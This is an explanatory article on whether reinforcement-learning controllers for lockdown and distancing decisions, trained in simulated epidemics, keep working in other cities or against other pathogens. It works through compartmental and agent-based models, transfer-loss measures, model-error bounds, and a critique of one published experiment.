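# Do Learned Epidemic Policies Transfer? Testing Reinforcement-Learning Controllers Across Cities and Diseases

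## How a simulated epidemic trains a controller, and what it means to move it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a sequence of decisions by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Since 2020 a number of research groups have applied it to epidemics. Their programs decide when to close schools, restrict travel or impose a lockdown, and because nobody can rehearse such decisions on a real population, the programs practise on a simulated one. The practice produces a controller, a rule that takes in what health authorities can observe about an outbreak and gives back a public-health measure. (The technical literature calls this rule a "policy", which invites confusion with what governments do.)

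A controller learns from one simulated place and one simulated pathogen, or from a limited range of them. The problem of transfer is whether it still works in another city or against another disease. Papers often conflate three claims: that the learned rule works elsewhere unchanged, that it works after being adjusted with local data, and that the same training procedure produces a good new rule when rerun on a new simulator. Each claim needs its own evidence, and telling them apart requires knowing something about what is inside the simulator.

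### The simulated epidemic

The simplest simulators are compartmental models, which sort a population into groups and track only the size of each group. In the SIR model, as Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, set it out, a population of constant size N consists of S susceptible, I infectious and R recovered people, and three equations give the daily flow between them:

dS/dt = −β S I / N

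dI/dt = β S I / N − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

The infection rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the daily rate at which infectious people recover, so that the average infection lasts 1/γ days. At the start of an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, and one case infects β people a day for 1/γ days. The product is the basic reproduction number:

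R0 = β × (1/γ) = β/γ

The second equation contains the same ratio and can be rewritten as dI/dt = γ I (R0 S/N − 1), so infections grow while R0 S/N is above 1 and shrink once it falls below 1. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day, R0 is 3, and a measure imposed at the start must cut transmission by more than two thirds for cases to fall.

R0 does not determine how fast an outbreak grows. A pathogen with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2 also has an R0 of 3, but early infections grow at a rate of β − γ, which is 0.4 per day instead of 0.2. In the week between decisions, the slower outbreak multiplies about fourfold and the faster one about sixteenfold. β also depends on the city as well as the pathogen. *Bayesian changepoint detection for epidemic models* defines it as the average number of daily contacts multiplied by the probability of passing on the disease. Ten contacts a day at 3% and fifteen at 2% both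 give 0.3. If a school closure removes four contacts a day, β drops to 0.18 in the first city and to 0.22 in the second. A controller given only case counts would receive the same input from both cities until it acted.

Many studies use the SEIR model, which adds a fourth group, the exposed, who are infected but cannot yet infect others.

A metapopulation model gives each district or city its own compartments and links them by travel. In Huang and Morris's version with two districts, the infectious population of district 1 follows

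dI₁/dt = β₁ S₁ I₁ / N₁ − γ₁ I₁ − m₁₂ I₁ + m₂₁ I₂

where m₁₂ is the rate at which people move from district 1 to district 2 and m₂₁ is the rate of the return flow. A travel restriction lowers the m terms, while a local closure lowers one district's β. A controller trained here can learn where to act as well as when, though whatever it learns about "where" depends on one particular travel map. Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues (2020), in *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe models of this kind that take their links from airline and commuter data. They consider them very useful early in an outbreak, when travel drives the spread, and for coarse measures such as reduced mobility. For school closures or voluntary home isolation they find them less useful, since within each district everyone mixes with everyone else.

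Agent-based models drop that assumption and simulate each person separately. Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, built one in which 1,000 people move hour by hour among homes, schools, shops, hair salons and a hospital. Each type of place has its own contact rates. Each infectious person k has an individual chance aₖ of infecting a contact, and a susceptible person's probability of escaping infection in a given hour is the product of (1 − aₖ) over the infectious people they meet. R0 results from the daily schedules rather than being entered as a setting. The extra detail allows the model to include masks, limits on gatherings, faulty tests and partial compliance, with each person having some probability of breaking the rules in any hour. Huang and Morris note that agent-based models need heavy computation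 and a lot of data, and are difficult to calibrate. Kompella and colleagues trained their controller in an invented community, drawing its ages from United States statistics and tuning the average chance of infection until deaths peaked after about 30 days, as they had in Sweden.

### The training loop

In this example, a controller chooses every Monday among "open", "distancing" and "lockdown" for a city of one million people. The state describes the outbreak, which starts with 1,000 people infectious. After the controller picks an action, the simulator runs the SIR equations forward seven days using that action's β. It then returns the next state and a reward, which here is minus the sum of the week's new infections and an economic cost in the same units. The figures below are invented, and γ = 0.1 throughout.

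| Action | β | New infections in the week | Economic cost | Reward | Infectious next Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.30 | 4,580 | 0 | −4,580 | 4,060 |
| Distancing | 0.18 | 1,690 | 1,000 | −2,690 | 1,750 |
| Lockdown | 0.08 | 520 | 2,500 | −3,020 | 870 |

Distancing earns a higher reward over one week, but a lockdown leaves half as many people infectious, and a week of lockdown followed by a week of distancing earns a total reward of about −5,490, compared with −6,650 for two weeks of distancing. The training algorithm therefore looks for the rule with the highest total reward over a whole simulated outbreak, or episode, usually with later rewards discounted a little. When the episode ends, the simulator resets and another begins. Kompella and colleagues used episodes of 120 simulated days and trained for roughly a million steps.

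In *EpidemiOptim*, Colas, Rouillon and colleagues (2020) ran a very similar loop. Each week their controller decided whether to impose a partial lockdown in an SEIR-type model fitted to Paris and its surrounding region, and it was penalized by a weighted sum of deaths and lost economic output. In a version that accepted any weighting, the controller always locked down when the weight on the economy was below about 0.2 and never did when it was above about 0.8. Any result about transfer therefore depends on the choice of weights, and no choice is neutral. Kompella and colleagues, for example, call their own scale for penalizing restrictions arbitrary. In their survey of the field, *Empowering Epidemic Response*, Liu, Liu and Liu (2026) add that a simple weighted sum can hide worthwhile compromises between health and livelihoods when the weights are badly chosen.

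Two families of algorithm recur in this literature. A deep Q-network (DQN), the value-based method that Colas and colleagues used, learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, training nudges the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state:

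Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α sets the size of the nudge, δ is the discount, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, instead learns the probability of choosing each action in each state, and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. As Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, PPO also bounds how much each update can change the rule, so that one lucky or unlucky batch of episodes does not wreck it.

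In both cases, the training city and pathogen together shape all of the finished network's weights, so a user can't separately adjust the transmission rate β or replace the travel map. A DQN's value estimates are, in effect, forecasts about the epidemic it was trained on.

### What can differ between training and use

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines context as whatever stays constant within an episode but varies between episodes. According to the survey, context can alter how the state evolves, what the controller observes, and how the reward scores the outcome. Differences between cities and between diseases affect all three.

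The contact network, travel pattern, population size and age structure, speed of transmission and people's compliance all affect how the epidemic develops. Compliance also changes what a measure does, so a lockdown that half the population ignores is effectively a different action from one that most people follow. A controller that takes raw case counts as input will respond wrongly in a city ten times larger than the one it was trained on, because the same count is a smaller share of the population. A controller whose input is a list of ten districts has no defined output for a city with twelve.

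Reporting changes what the controller observes. Five hundred reported cases represent 1,000 infections if testing finds half of all infections, and 5,000 if it finds a tenth. The delay before symptoms has a similar effect, because people seldom get tested before they feel ill. If ten days pass between infection and report, an outbreak growing at 0.2 per day will have grown about sevenfold by the time the figures arrive, and one growing at 0.4 per day more than fiftyfold.

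Hospital capacity typically enters through the reward. Kompella and colleagues penalise their controller only for critical patients in excess of capacity, which they set at 10 beds for 1,000 people. In a town of the same size with five beds, the same rule applied to the same outbreak would allow up to twice as many critical patients as the hospital could take, and the controller could not detect this from the test results and hospital admissions it receives. Capacity is then a hidden parameter, meaning that it affects the outcome but is not among the controller's observations.

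### Frozen, refitted and retrained controllers

A frozen controller is used in the new setting without further training or refitting. This matches what Kirk and colleagues call zero-shot transfer, which allows no training in the test setting and no data from it beforehand. A frozen controller can still have memory. If its network keeps track of the outbreak so far, it may respond differently in week ten than in week one, even though the numbers it learned in training don't change. In a small example, Kompella and colleagues applied a controller trained on 1,000 people, unchanged, to a simulated town of 10,000 and found that it performed well. Only the population size differed, while the disease and people's habits stayed the same. They also note that their simulator gives broadly similar results at both sizes when other settings stay in proportion.

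A refitted controller re-estimates its epidemic model from local data before or while it acts. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) describes one. Every ten days, the program uses new counts of occupied intensive-care beds to update its estimates of four infection rates, one for each level of restriction from none to full lockdown. It then draws 25 plausible sets of rates and current conditions, simulates many 100-day futures for each, learns Q-values from them, averages the results and applies the best action for the next ten days. The model's structure and the planning procedure carry over to a new outbreak, while the infection rates come from the new outbreak's data. Refitting corrects only for differences in what it re-estimates. The program fixes the incubation and recovery rates in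 advance, so more bed counts would not correct the model for a pathogen with a much longer incubation period.

A controller retrained in a new setting keeps its algorithm but nothing it learned before. *EpidemiOptim* is a software toolbox built for this purpose, and it lets users swap in another epidemic model or cost function and run the training again. Success shows that the algorithm is portable, but not that the rule learned in Paris would work elsewhere. Retraining also requires a simulator of the new place, because a real epidemic is far too short to learn in. Iannucci and colleagues tested this with a standard Q-learning controller that learned only as the epidemic unfolded. Over 300 days it made 30 updates to a table of 800 entries (200 levels of bed occupancy by four actions). It reacted late and weakly, and intensive-care occupancy rose above England's recorded peak.

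### Near and far transfer

The difficulty of a test depends on where the new setting lies relative to the training settings. If a controller trained on outbreaks with R0 between 1.5 and 3, a test at 2.2 is interpolation and a test at 5 is extrapolation. The boundary is less obvious with several parameters. If the controller trained on crowded cities with a slow pathogen and sparse cities with a fast one, a crowded city with a fast pathogen is a new combination of familiar values. Kirk and colleagues call such a case combinatorial interpolation when it lies between the training combinations, and extrapolation when it lies beyond them.

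Packer and colleagues measured how well controllers perform inside and outside their training conditions on six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a robot walk. PPO succeeded in 78% of episodes when training and testing used one fixed environment. When both drew physical parameters from the same range, a form of domain randomisation, it succeeded in 71%. On parameters outside the training conditions, it succeeded in 48%. Results varied widely by task. On a one-legged hopping robot the three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%, whereas on the pole task a related algorithm, A2C, succeeded in 94% of episodes outside the training conditions. These percentages come from 2018 experiments on simple mechanical simulations and do not carry over to epidemics, but reports on epidemic controllers also need to say which kind of test a controller has passed.

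### Measuring the loss

Write J_T(π) for the average total reward that a controller π earns in the target setting T. Let π_T be a controller trained in the target and π_S one trained in the source, that is, elsewhere. Then

transfer loss = J_T(π_T) − J_T(π_S)

Both terms refer to the same city and the same disease. A more common measure, the generalisation gap, takes one controller and subtracts its test reward from its training reward. This can mislead badly for epidemics. If a controller is moved from a severe disease to a mild one, its reward will probably rise because fewer people fall ill whatever it does, so the gap will look excellent even if the controller imposes pointless lockdowns. Kirk and colleagues also warn that a controller that acts at random is likely to have a perfect gap of zero, and that the size of the gap may mean little when rewards in the two settings are not comparable.

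Transfer loss avoids the second difficulty but not every form of the first, since a small loss may only mean that the controller trained in the target setting also performs poorly. A fair test therefore compares the transferred controller with three alternatives in the target setting: a controller trained there, a simple threshold rule, and no action. The rewards below, also invented, show why each comparison is necessary.

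| Target | Trained there | Transferred | Threshold rule | No action | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | −100 | −110 | −180 | −400 | 10 |
| City B | −100 | −130 | −120 | −400 | 30 |
| City C | −20 | −22 | −21 | −22 | 2 |

The controller transferred well to City A. In City B it does much better than taking no action but worse than a simple rule, so a paper that reported only the comparison with no action could call the transfer a success. City C has the smallest loss of the three, but the controller is least useful there because doing nothing scores the same. A controller trained in the target city is also needed, to distinguish a poor transfer from a city where every controller performs poorly.

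The threshold rule is the easiest comparison to rig, because a badly chosen threshold makes any learned controller look good. One benchmark in Kompella and colleagues' study imposes the strictest restrictions once 10 people are infected and lifts them all 30 days later. A variant that relaxes restrictions in steps of ten days did much better, and their learned controller still beat it. Iannucci and colleagues had the program search for the best bed-occupancy thresholds as the outbreak proceeded. The resulting rule scored almost as well as Q-learning when the penalty for restrictions was small, but Q-learning pulled ahead when it was larger. Threshold rules can also transfer badly. Ten infected people are 1% of a community of 1,000 but 0.1% of a town of 10,000, so a rule carried over as a raw number would trigger at a much earlier stage of the larger town's outbreak. The threshold therefore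 needs to be tuned in the target setting as carefully as the controller trained there.

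## Theory: why the best response to one outbreak can fail in another

A threshold rule that works in one city can fail in another of the same size if their pathogens spread at different speeds. Suppose both cities have many millions of people, infectious people recover at a rate of γ = 0.1 per day, and case figures arrive ten days late. The rule is to cut contacts by 60% as soon as the figures show 10 infections. One pathogen has a transmission rate of β = 0.2 per day and the other β = 0.8, values at which researchers have also tested trained controllers. Early in an outbreak, infections multiply by e^((β − γ)t) over t days.

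| Step | Slower pathogen | Faster pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| β with no measure | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| R0 = β/γ | 2 | 8 |
| Growth rate per day, β − γ | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Infections by the time the count of 10 arrives | 10 × e^(0.1 × 10) ≈ 27 | 10 × e^(0.7 × 10) ≈ 11,000 |
| β under the measure, 0.4 × β | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Growth rate under the measure | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Result | Infections shrink by about 2% a day | Infections double every 0.693/0.22 ≈ 3 days |
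| Infections ten days later | 22 | 99,000 |

Against the faster pathogen, the rule acts when there are already 400 times as many infections, and its 60% cut in transmission is too small. To make infections fall, a measure has to cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/R0, which is 50% for the slower pathogen and 87.5% for the faster one. Even if the 60% cut were in force from the first day and never lifted, 32% of the population would be infectious at the peak, compared with 15% for the slower pathogen with no measure. These shares come from the SIR model, in which the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. R is the reproduction number with any measure in place, which is 3.2 in the first case and 2 in the second.

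Using the faster pathogen's rule on the slower one is less dangerous than the reverse. A 90% cut, which is strong enough for the faster pathogen, would bring 27 infections with the slower one down to one in about 41 days, compared with 165 days for the 60% cut. The stricter rule is wasteful only if a day of it costs more than four times as much as a day of the milder one.

### The cost of acting a week late

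*Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) examines how much depends on the timing of restrictions. It models an SIR epidemic with an R0 of 3 and infections lasting 14 days on average, and looks for the plan that gives the lowest peak when a society can keep up restrictions for only 28 days. The paper proves that the best plan has two phases. The first holds the reproduction number at exactly 1, so the number of infectious people stays level while the pool of susceptible people shrinks. The second cuts transmission to zero for the remaining days. This plan lowers the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%. A constant restriction with a well-chosen strictness and starting date does almost as well.

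If the same plan starts a week late, the peak is barely lower than with no measures. Starting a week early is also worse than starting on time, because a second wave follows, but that wave is slower and smaller than the one after a late start.

The plan is so sensitive because it relies on some people catching the disease early, which leaves fewer to catch it later. The best starting date therefore falls while infections are still growing almost exponentially. With these parameters, the early growth rate is 2/14, or about 0.14 per day, so infections multiply by about 2.7 in a week. An early start can still be corrected before the peak, but after a late start the highest peak is the level already reached on the day the measure begins, which later action can't lower.

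A controller moved to a faster disease makes this mistake even when it acts on schedule. In the worked example, the faster outbreak passed 27 infections between eight and nine days before the rule took effect. The rule was therefore more than a week late compared with its timing in the slower outbreak, and Morris and colleagues found that mistiming does more harm when an epidemic moves faster.

Their result applies to a measure with a fixed time limit, meant only to lower the peak. A controller that can keep restrictions going for months, or that has to minimise total deaths, need not start on the steepest part of the curve. They also found that a weak measure that lowers R0 by 25% throughout the epidemic adds little to a perfectly timed intervention but removes much of the penalty for a late one. Training in a simulator where timing never goes wrong gives a controller no reward for guarding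 against late interventions.

### When the measure does not suit the disease

Timing and strength are not the only things that change between diseases. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, studied two measures that depend on recognising symptoms: isolating people who are ill, and tracing and quarantining their contacts. They showed that success depends on R0 and on a second quantity, θ, the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any. If isolation works on a fraction ε of people with symptoms and starts as soon as symptoms appear, the reproduction number becomes

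R = R0 (1 − ε + εθ)

With perfect isolation (ε = 1), this equals R0 × θ, so isolation alone can stop an outbreak only if θ is below 1/R0, meaning that each case infects fewer than one person, on average, before falling ill.

For SARS, Fraser and colleagues estimated an R0 of 2 to 4 and a θ below 11%. Patients seemed to be most infectious some days after they fell ill, which left time to isolate them. For influenza, they estimated a θ between 30% and 50%. Suppose both diseases have an R0 of 4 and health workers isolate 90% of people with symptoms. For SARS, with θ at its upper limit of 11%, R is 4 × (0.1 + 0.099), or about 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. For influenza, with a θ of 40%, R is 4 × (0.1 + 0.36), or about 1.8, and the outbreak keeps growing. Contact tracing helps little against influenza in practice, because people fall ill about two days after infection and are infectious for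 only three or four days. Isolation could still control a strain with a low R0, since at a θ of 50%, perfect isolation succeeds for any R0 below 2.

These are best-case figures, since they assume that isolation is immediate and that tracing, where used, finds every contact. Any delay between falling ill and being isolated raises the effective θ.

A controller trained on a SARS-like disease would learn that isolation is enough and that closing schools causes disruption without much benefit. Both lessons would be wrong for a typical influenza pandemic, and the reason would not be visible in daily case counts. θ is hidden unless someone measures it. Fraser and colleagues point out that it can be estimated by tracing contacts among the first few hundred cases, so designers could include it in the controller's observations.

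Cities differ in these respects too. In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) list many factors besides R0 and θ that affect whether an outbreak can be controlled, including the time between one infection and the next, people's willingness to follow rules, and the number of cases that tracing teams can handle. The same pathogen may be controllable in a well-resourced place but not in a poor one. They also note that θ can change during an outbreak. When more people with symptoms stay at home, a larger share of the remaining transmission comes from people without symptoms, so θ rises because isolation is working. A controller that had learned to treat isolation as useless when θ is high might then drop it just as it took effect.

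### How model errors accumulate

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, gives a general limit on how far a wrong simulator can mislead. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for a real system and a simulator that share the same states and actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The simulator can be wrong in two ways. Let ε_R be its largest error in the expected reward of a step. Let ε_T be its largest error in predicting the next state, found by adding up the absolute differences between the true and simulated probabilities of every possible next state. Half of ε_T is the share of probability that the simulator puts in the wrong place. For any controller and any starting state,

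|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − δ) + δ ε_T / (2(1 − δ)²)

where V is the controller's expected total reward in reality, V̂ is the figure the simulator gives, and δ is the discount on later rewards.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ), is roughly the number of future steps that carry weight. An error in the reward counts once per step, so its total effect is proportional to the horizon. An error about the next state lasts longer, because the real epidemic is then in a state the simulator did not predict, and every later reward may also be wrong. Such an error can occur at any step and affect all the remaining steps, so the second term contains the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes that errors about how the state evolves are more serious than errors in the reward. Without discounting, the limit over H steps is ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4.

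Lobel and Parr showed that this limit is too pessimistic over long horizons, since it lets the simulator misplace the same probability again and again. After t steps, reality and simulation still share at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t of their probability. Using this, they derived a smaller limit:

|V − V̂| ≤ H − (1 − ε_R)(2/ε_T)[1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H]

For the discounted version, there is a pair of models whose error equals the limit exactly, so no general formula based on ε_R and ε_T alone can give a tighter limit.

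The limit on transfer loss is twice as large because training picks the controller that scores best in the simulator, and those scores may be too high for that controller and too low for the one that is really best. The table assumes weekly decisions, correct rewards and a simulator that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step (ε_T = 0.02).

| Weekly decisions | Highest possible total reward | Original limit on error | Lobel and Parr's limit | Resulting limit on transfer loss |
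|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (about 120 days) | 17 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 (15% of the maximum) |
| 52 | 52 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 22.6 (43%) |
| 104 | 104 | 53.6 | 39.2 | 78.3 (75%) |

A simulator that is good enough for planning one wave may therefore guarantee very little over two years. But these are worst cases. If the same measures are best in both the simulator and reality, the transfer loss is zero no matter how wrong the forecasts are.

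The lemma also has a weakness that matters particularly for epidemics, which is that ε_T depends on whether the predicted states coincide and not on how far apart they are. If 10,000 people are infectious at the start and γ = 0.1, after a week there will be about 40,600 with β = 0.30 and 43,500 with β = 0.31, and chance moves either figure by only about 500. The 7% difference would hardly matter to a health ministry, but because the two forecasts almost never produce the same state, ε_T is close to its maximum of 2 and the lemma allows almost any loss. The lemma explains why errors build up over a long horizon, but it cannot guarantee that a particular epidemic controller will transfer.

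Lobel and Parr mention related work on models in which similar states lead to similar next states. In these models the size of an error does matter, but a growing epidemic still magnifies small errors. If the growth rate is off by 0.01 per day, the forecast will be off by a factor of two after ten weeks.

### Hidden parameters and the need for memory

If β is always 0.3 in training, the numbers of susceptible, infectious and recovered people are enough to predict what comes next, so a controller that observes them needs no memory. They are no longer enough when β could be anything between 0.2 and 0.8, because the same three numbers could describe an outbreak that will double in a week or in a day.

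Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) generalized this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They described a game in which each episode takes place in a single world, drawn at random from all those consistent with the controller's training and kept hidden from the controller. They proved that if the draw gives each world its correct probability, a controller's average score in this game equals its expected score in the new setting. The game is partly observed even if every world in it is fully observed. The best controller therefore generally has to remember what has happened so far and adapt to it, unless one fixed rule is best in every possible world.

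An experiment with pictures of clothing illustrates the problem. A program guessed what each picture showed until it was right, losing a point for every wrong guess. After training on 10,000 pictures, a DQN had learned to give its single best answer, which was always correct in training. When that answer was wrong for a new picture, the DQN repeated it until time ran out. A version that tried the labels from most to least likely did just as well in training and much better on new pictures.

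Two of the proofs use examples small enough to check by hand. In the first, an action earns 1 point per step in 95% of the possible worlds and loses c points per step in the other 5%. Always taking the action is best in 95% of worlds, but its average score per step is 0.95 − 0.05c, which is negative when c exceeds 19. Similarly, leaving a city open could be the right response to 19 of 20 plausible pathogens and still be a bad general rule if the twentieth does enough harm.

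In the second example there are two equally likely worlds. Action 1 earns 1 point in world A and loses 2 in world B, action 2 loses 2 in world A and earns 1 in world B, and doing nothing earns 0 in both. Each action loses half a point on average, so a controller without memory should do nothing, although that is not the best choice in either world. A controller with a memory of its rewards can try action 1 once, losing half a point on average, then use the result to identify the world and earn 1 point at every later step.

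A controller can infer some of the missing information about an epidemic without experimenting. In the worked example, the reported number of infections rises from 10 to about 13 in three days if β is 0.2, and to about 82 if β is 0.8. A controller that stores earlier reports can tell these cases apart without delaying the measure, because the figures that arrive during the measure's first ten days still reflect growth before it began.

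The effect of a measure is harder to learn because a controller can observe it only after imposing the measure. If closing schools lowers the transmission rate β from 0.3 to 0.18 in one city and to 0.22 in another, infections a week after closure are about a third higher in the second city. With a ten-day delay in the data, the controller doesn't receive those figures until 17 days after closure.

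Domain randomisation alone does not remove this difficulty. If a controller without memory trains on many values of β and sees only current counts, it has to learn one response to each count, a compromise across all the pathogens that could have produced that count. A recurrent network, a short history of reports among the inputs, or a model refitted to local data by Bayesian methods can provide memory. Ghosh and colleagues also tested their own method, which trains four linked controllers on overlapping samples of the training conditions. On unseen levels, it beat PPO in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. Games are weak evidence about epidemics, but the proofs do not depend on them.

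### What feedback can and cannot correct

Most learned controllers choose a measure again every week from the latest figures instead of following a fixed plan, and this feedback can compensate for a wrong model. Suppose the rule in the worked example has two more steps, a 75% cut and a 90% cut, and moves up a step whenever figures gathered under the current measure still show growth. It stops at 60% against the slower pathogen but goes on to 90% against the faster one, which lowers β to 0.08 and makes infections fall, without anyone having to know β. If the figures are one day old, infections peak at about 28. If they are ten days old, the rule ends up at the same measure, but only after infections have risen from 11,000 to 99,000 and then to about 270,000.

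Köhler, Schwenkel and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and optimal predictive control of the COVID-19 outbreak*, tested the value of feedback on a model of the epidemic in Germany. They computed a 100-week plan that minimised deaths while burdening society no more than a cautious, step-by-step reopening. When the model was exactly right, the plan reduced deaths to 26% of the number under that reopening. The same fixed plan could perform poorly when they changed the model's parameters, even though each new version still fitted the German data. Recomputing the plan every week from the current state of the outbreak kept the epidemic under control, even when the calculations still used the original, now incorrect model. Di Lauro, Kiss and colleagues (2020), in *Covid-19 and Flattening the Curve*, also found that simple feedback made an optimal plan more robust to imperfect measurements and to an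 epidemic that did not behave as modelled.

How well a policy works also depends on the signal it responds to. *Lockdown interventions in SIR model* (2021) compares a feedback rule that responds to the share of people infected with one that responds to the reproduction number. Under some assumptions, the rule based on the share infected is close to optimal and outperforms the other.

These results are a serious objection to any claim that a controller must fail once its model is wrong, but they apply less directly to a frozen neural network. The program that Köhler and colleagues used solves a new planning problem every week, so it can work out a response to an unfamiliar situation. A frozen network can only apply what it learned in training. If it was trained on the slower pathogen and always acted at around 27 infections, its training never included 11,000, and nothing guarantees that it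 would respond to that many with a stricter measure. The errors in the German study were also moderate, since every alternative model had to fit the same outbreak.

Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, calculated how long the feedback delay can be if authorities are to steer a growing epidemic along a chosen path by adjusting measures in response to daily test reports. With a reasonable margin for error, the growth rate multiplied by the total delay must stay below 0.156, so the delay must be shorter than about a quarter of the doubling time. In the outbreaks that Casella examined in China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom, measures took 9 to 12 days to show up in the reports, while cases doubled every four to six days even after the first slowdown. With delays that long, steering would be feasible only with a reproduction number below about 1.1. Halving the delay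 would raise that limit to 1.2. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) also finds that feedback becomes unstable when the delay is too long compared with the infectious period.

In the worked example, the product is 1 for the slower pathogen and 7 for the faster one, so both are far beyond the limit. The slower outbreak still ends because the 60% cut is strong enough to suppress it without fine adjustment. Casella likewise concluded that strong suppression of COVID-19 can work despite the delay if it begins early. The limit comes from the theory of linear controllers, and Casella notes that no theorem extends it to all controllers. A learned controller might do somewhat better, but it cannot respond to figures before they arrive.

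Adapting can also bring little benefit. *Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs* compares adaptive and fixed strategies in simulated outbreaks, accounting for the time decisions take. The strategies differed only in the largest 2.5% of outbreaks that spread to multiple premises, and the cost of those rare outbreaks outweighed the benefits of adapting.

Feedback is enough when figures arrive well within one doubling time, the controller has a measure strong enough to bring R below 1 and has learned to escalate to it, and the difference between the old setting and the new one shows up in the figures. Even without delay, feedback can fail if a parameter is hidden. In a city where testing finds a smaller share of infections, a controller that holds reported cases at its usual target allows more actual infections without any sign of the increase in its figures.

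In other cases the figures show that something is wrong but not how to fix it. Against an influenza strain with an R0 of 4 and a θ of 40%, a controller trained on SARS would see cases rising and isolate more people. But even at 100% isolation R would be 1.6, so a different measure, such as closing schools, would be needed. The controller couldn't tell this from the rising case count, because cases would also rise if more isolation were the remedy.

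## Simulation experiments that change the pathogen

The transmission rates in the worked example, β = 0.2 and β = 0.8, come from an experiment that ran frozen controllers on pathogens they were not trained on. In *Dynamic Noises of Multi-Agent Environments Can Improve Generalization*, Akrout, Feriani and McLeod (2022) used PPO to train controllers that choose among staying open, social distancing and lockdown. They wanted to know whether a controller performs better on a new pathogen if it was trained on outbreaks that include randomness.

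They built three simulators of one disease, all with γ = 0.1. The first solves the SIR equations, so the same actions always lead to the same outbreak. The second solves the same equations but shifts the numbers of susceptible, infectious and recovered people at every step by a random amount between 1 and 10. The third is an agent-based model in which each infected person has a probability of β/N per day of infecting each susceptible person, and recovers after ten days. Its outbreaks differ from run to run because infections happen at random.

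Akrout and colleagues trained controllers in each simulator at β = 0.2 and β = 0.8 and scored them over 5,000 episodes. The table shows the share of decisions that went to each action and the average reward.

| Simulator | β | Lockdown | Distancing | Open | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.2 | 0.8% | 42.1% | 57.1% | 0.77 |
| Deterministic | 0.8 | 4.2% | 0.9% | 94.9% | 0.78 |
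| Noise added to the state | 0.2 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | −0.16 |
| Noise added to the state | 0.8 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% | −0.15 |
| Agent-based | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 0.84 |
| Agent-based | 0.8 | 0.7% | 20.1% | 79.1% | 0.85 |

For the transfer test, they drew β at random between 0.2 and 0.8 and ran the controllers without further training. The average reward fell by about 8% in the deterministic version and by 2.3% in the agent-based one. In the version with added noise, the average reward stayed negative. They concluded that the natural randomness of agent-based models helps a controller generalise, while noise added without domain knowledge does harm.

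### Whether randomness made the difference

The 8% and 2.3% drops probably come from different simulators. Akrout and colleagues write that they trained and evaluated a controller in each environment, which implies that they tested the deterministic controller in the deterministic simulator and the agent-based controller in the agent-based one. If so, the smaller drop could be due to the simulator rather than the controller. Testing each controller in the other simulator would resolve this, but they don't report doing so.

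The two simulators also differ in more than randomness. In the SIR equations, a tenth of infectious people recover every day from the start, whereas in the agent-based model nobody recovers until the tenth day. At β = 0.2, early infections therefore grow by about 15% a day in the agent-based model and about 10% in the equations. Because the agent-based model simulates people one by one, small outbreaks can also die out by chance, which never happens in the equations. With an R0 of 2 and a single first case, the outbreak dies out about one time in five, and in those episodes a controller that leaves everything open does no harm.

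The agent-based model also lacks the features that usually justify the extra computation. Everyone is in contact with everyone else, so it has no households, schools or workplaces. Akrout and colleagues chose this arrangement to keep the average outbreak close to the equations. Their result therefore doesn't extend to models like that of Kompella and colleagues, in which people meet in particular places at particular hours.

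A bigger problem is that the rewards hardly seem to depend on controlling the disease. At β = 0.8, R0 is 8, and restrictions on one day in twenty cannot contain an outbreak that fast. Unless episodes lasted only a week or two, or "open" already included some precautions, more than four fifths of the population caught the disease under the deterministic controller, which still earned a reward of 0.78. The agent-based controller did almost nothing at β = 0.2 and earned 0.84. Akrout and colleagues give neither the reward function nor the effect of each action on β, so a reader can't tell how much each infection lowered the reward.

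The action shares support the same conclusion. Against the faster pathogen, the deterministic controller cut its restrictions from 43% of decisions to 5%, while the agent-based controller raised them from under 1% to 21%, yet the reward barely changed for either. Either response might be sensible. A fast outbreak in a small population ends within a few weeks, after which restrictions achieve nothing, so a low share of restricted days may only reflect a long quiet period at the end of each episode. But if opposite behaviours score alike, a small drop in reward is weak evidence that a controller has learned something transferable. City C in the earlier table of invented rewards had the same problem. Akrout and colleagues did not report scores for a rule that always stays open or for controllers trained at the intermediate values of β, so their percentages measure a generalisation gap, not a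 transfer loss.

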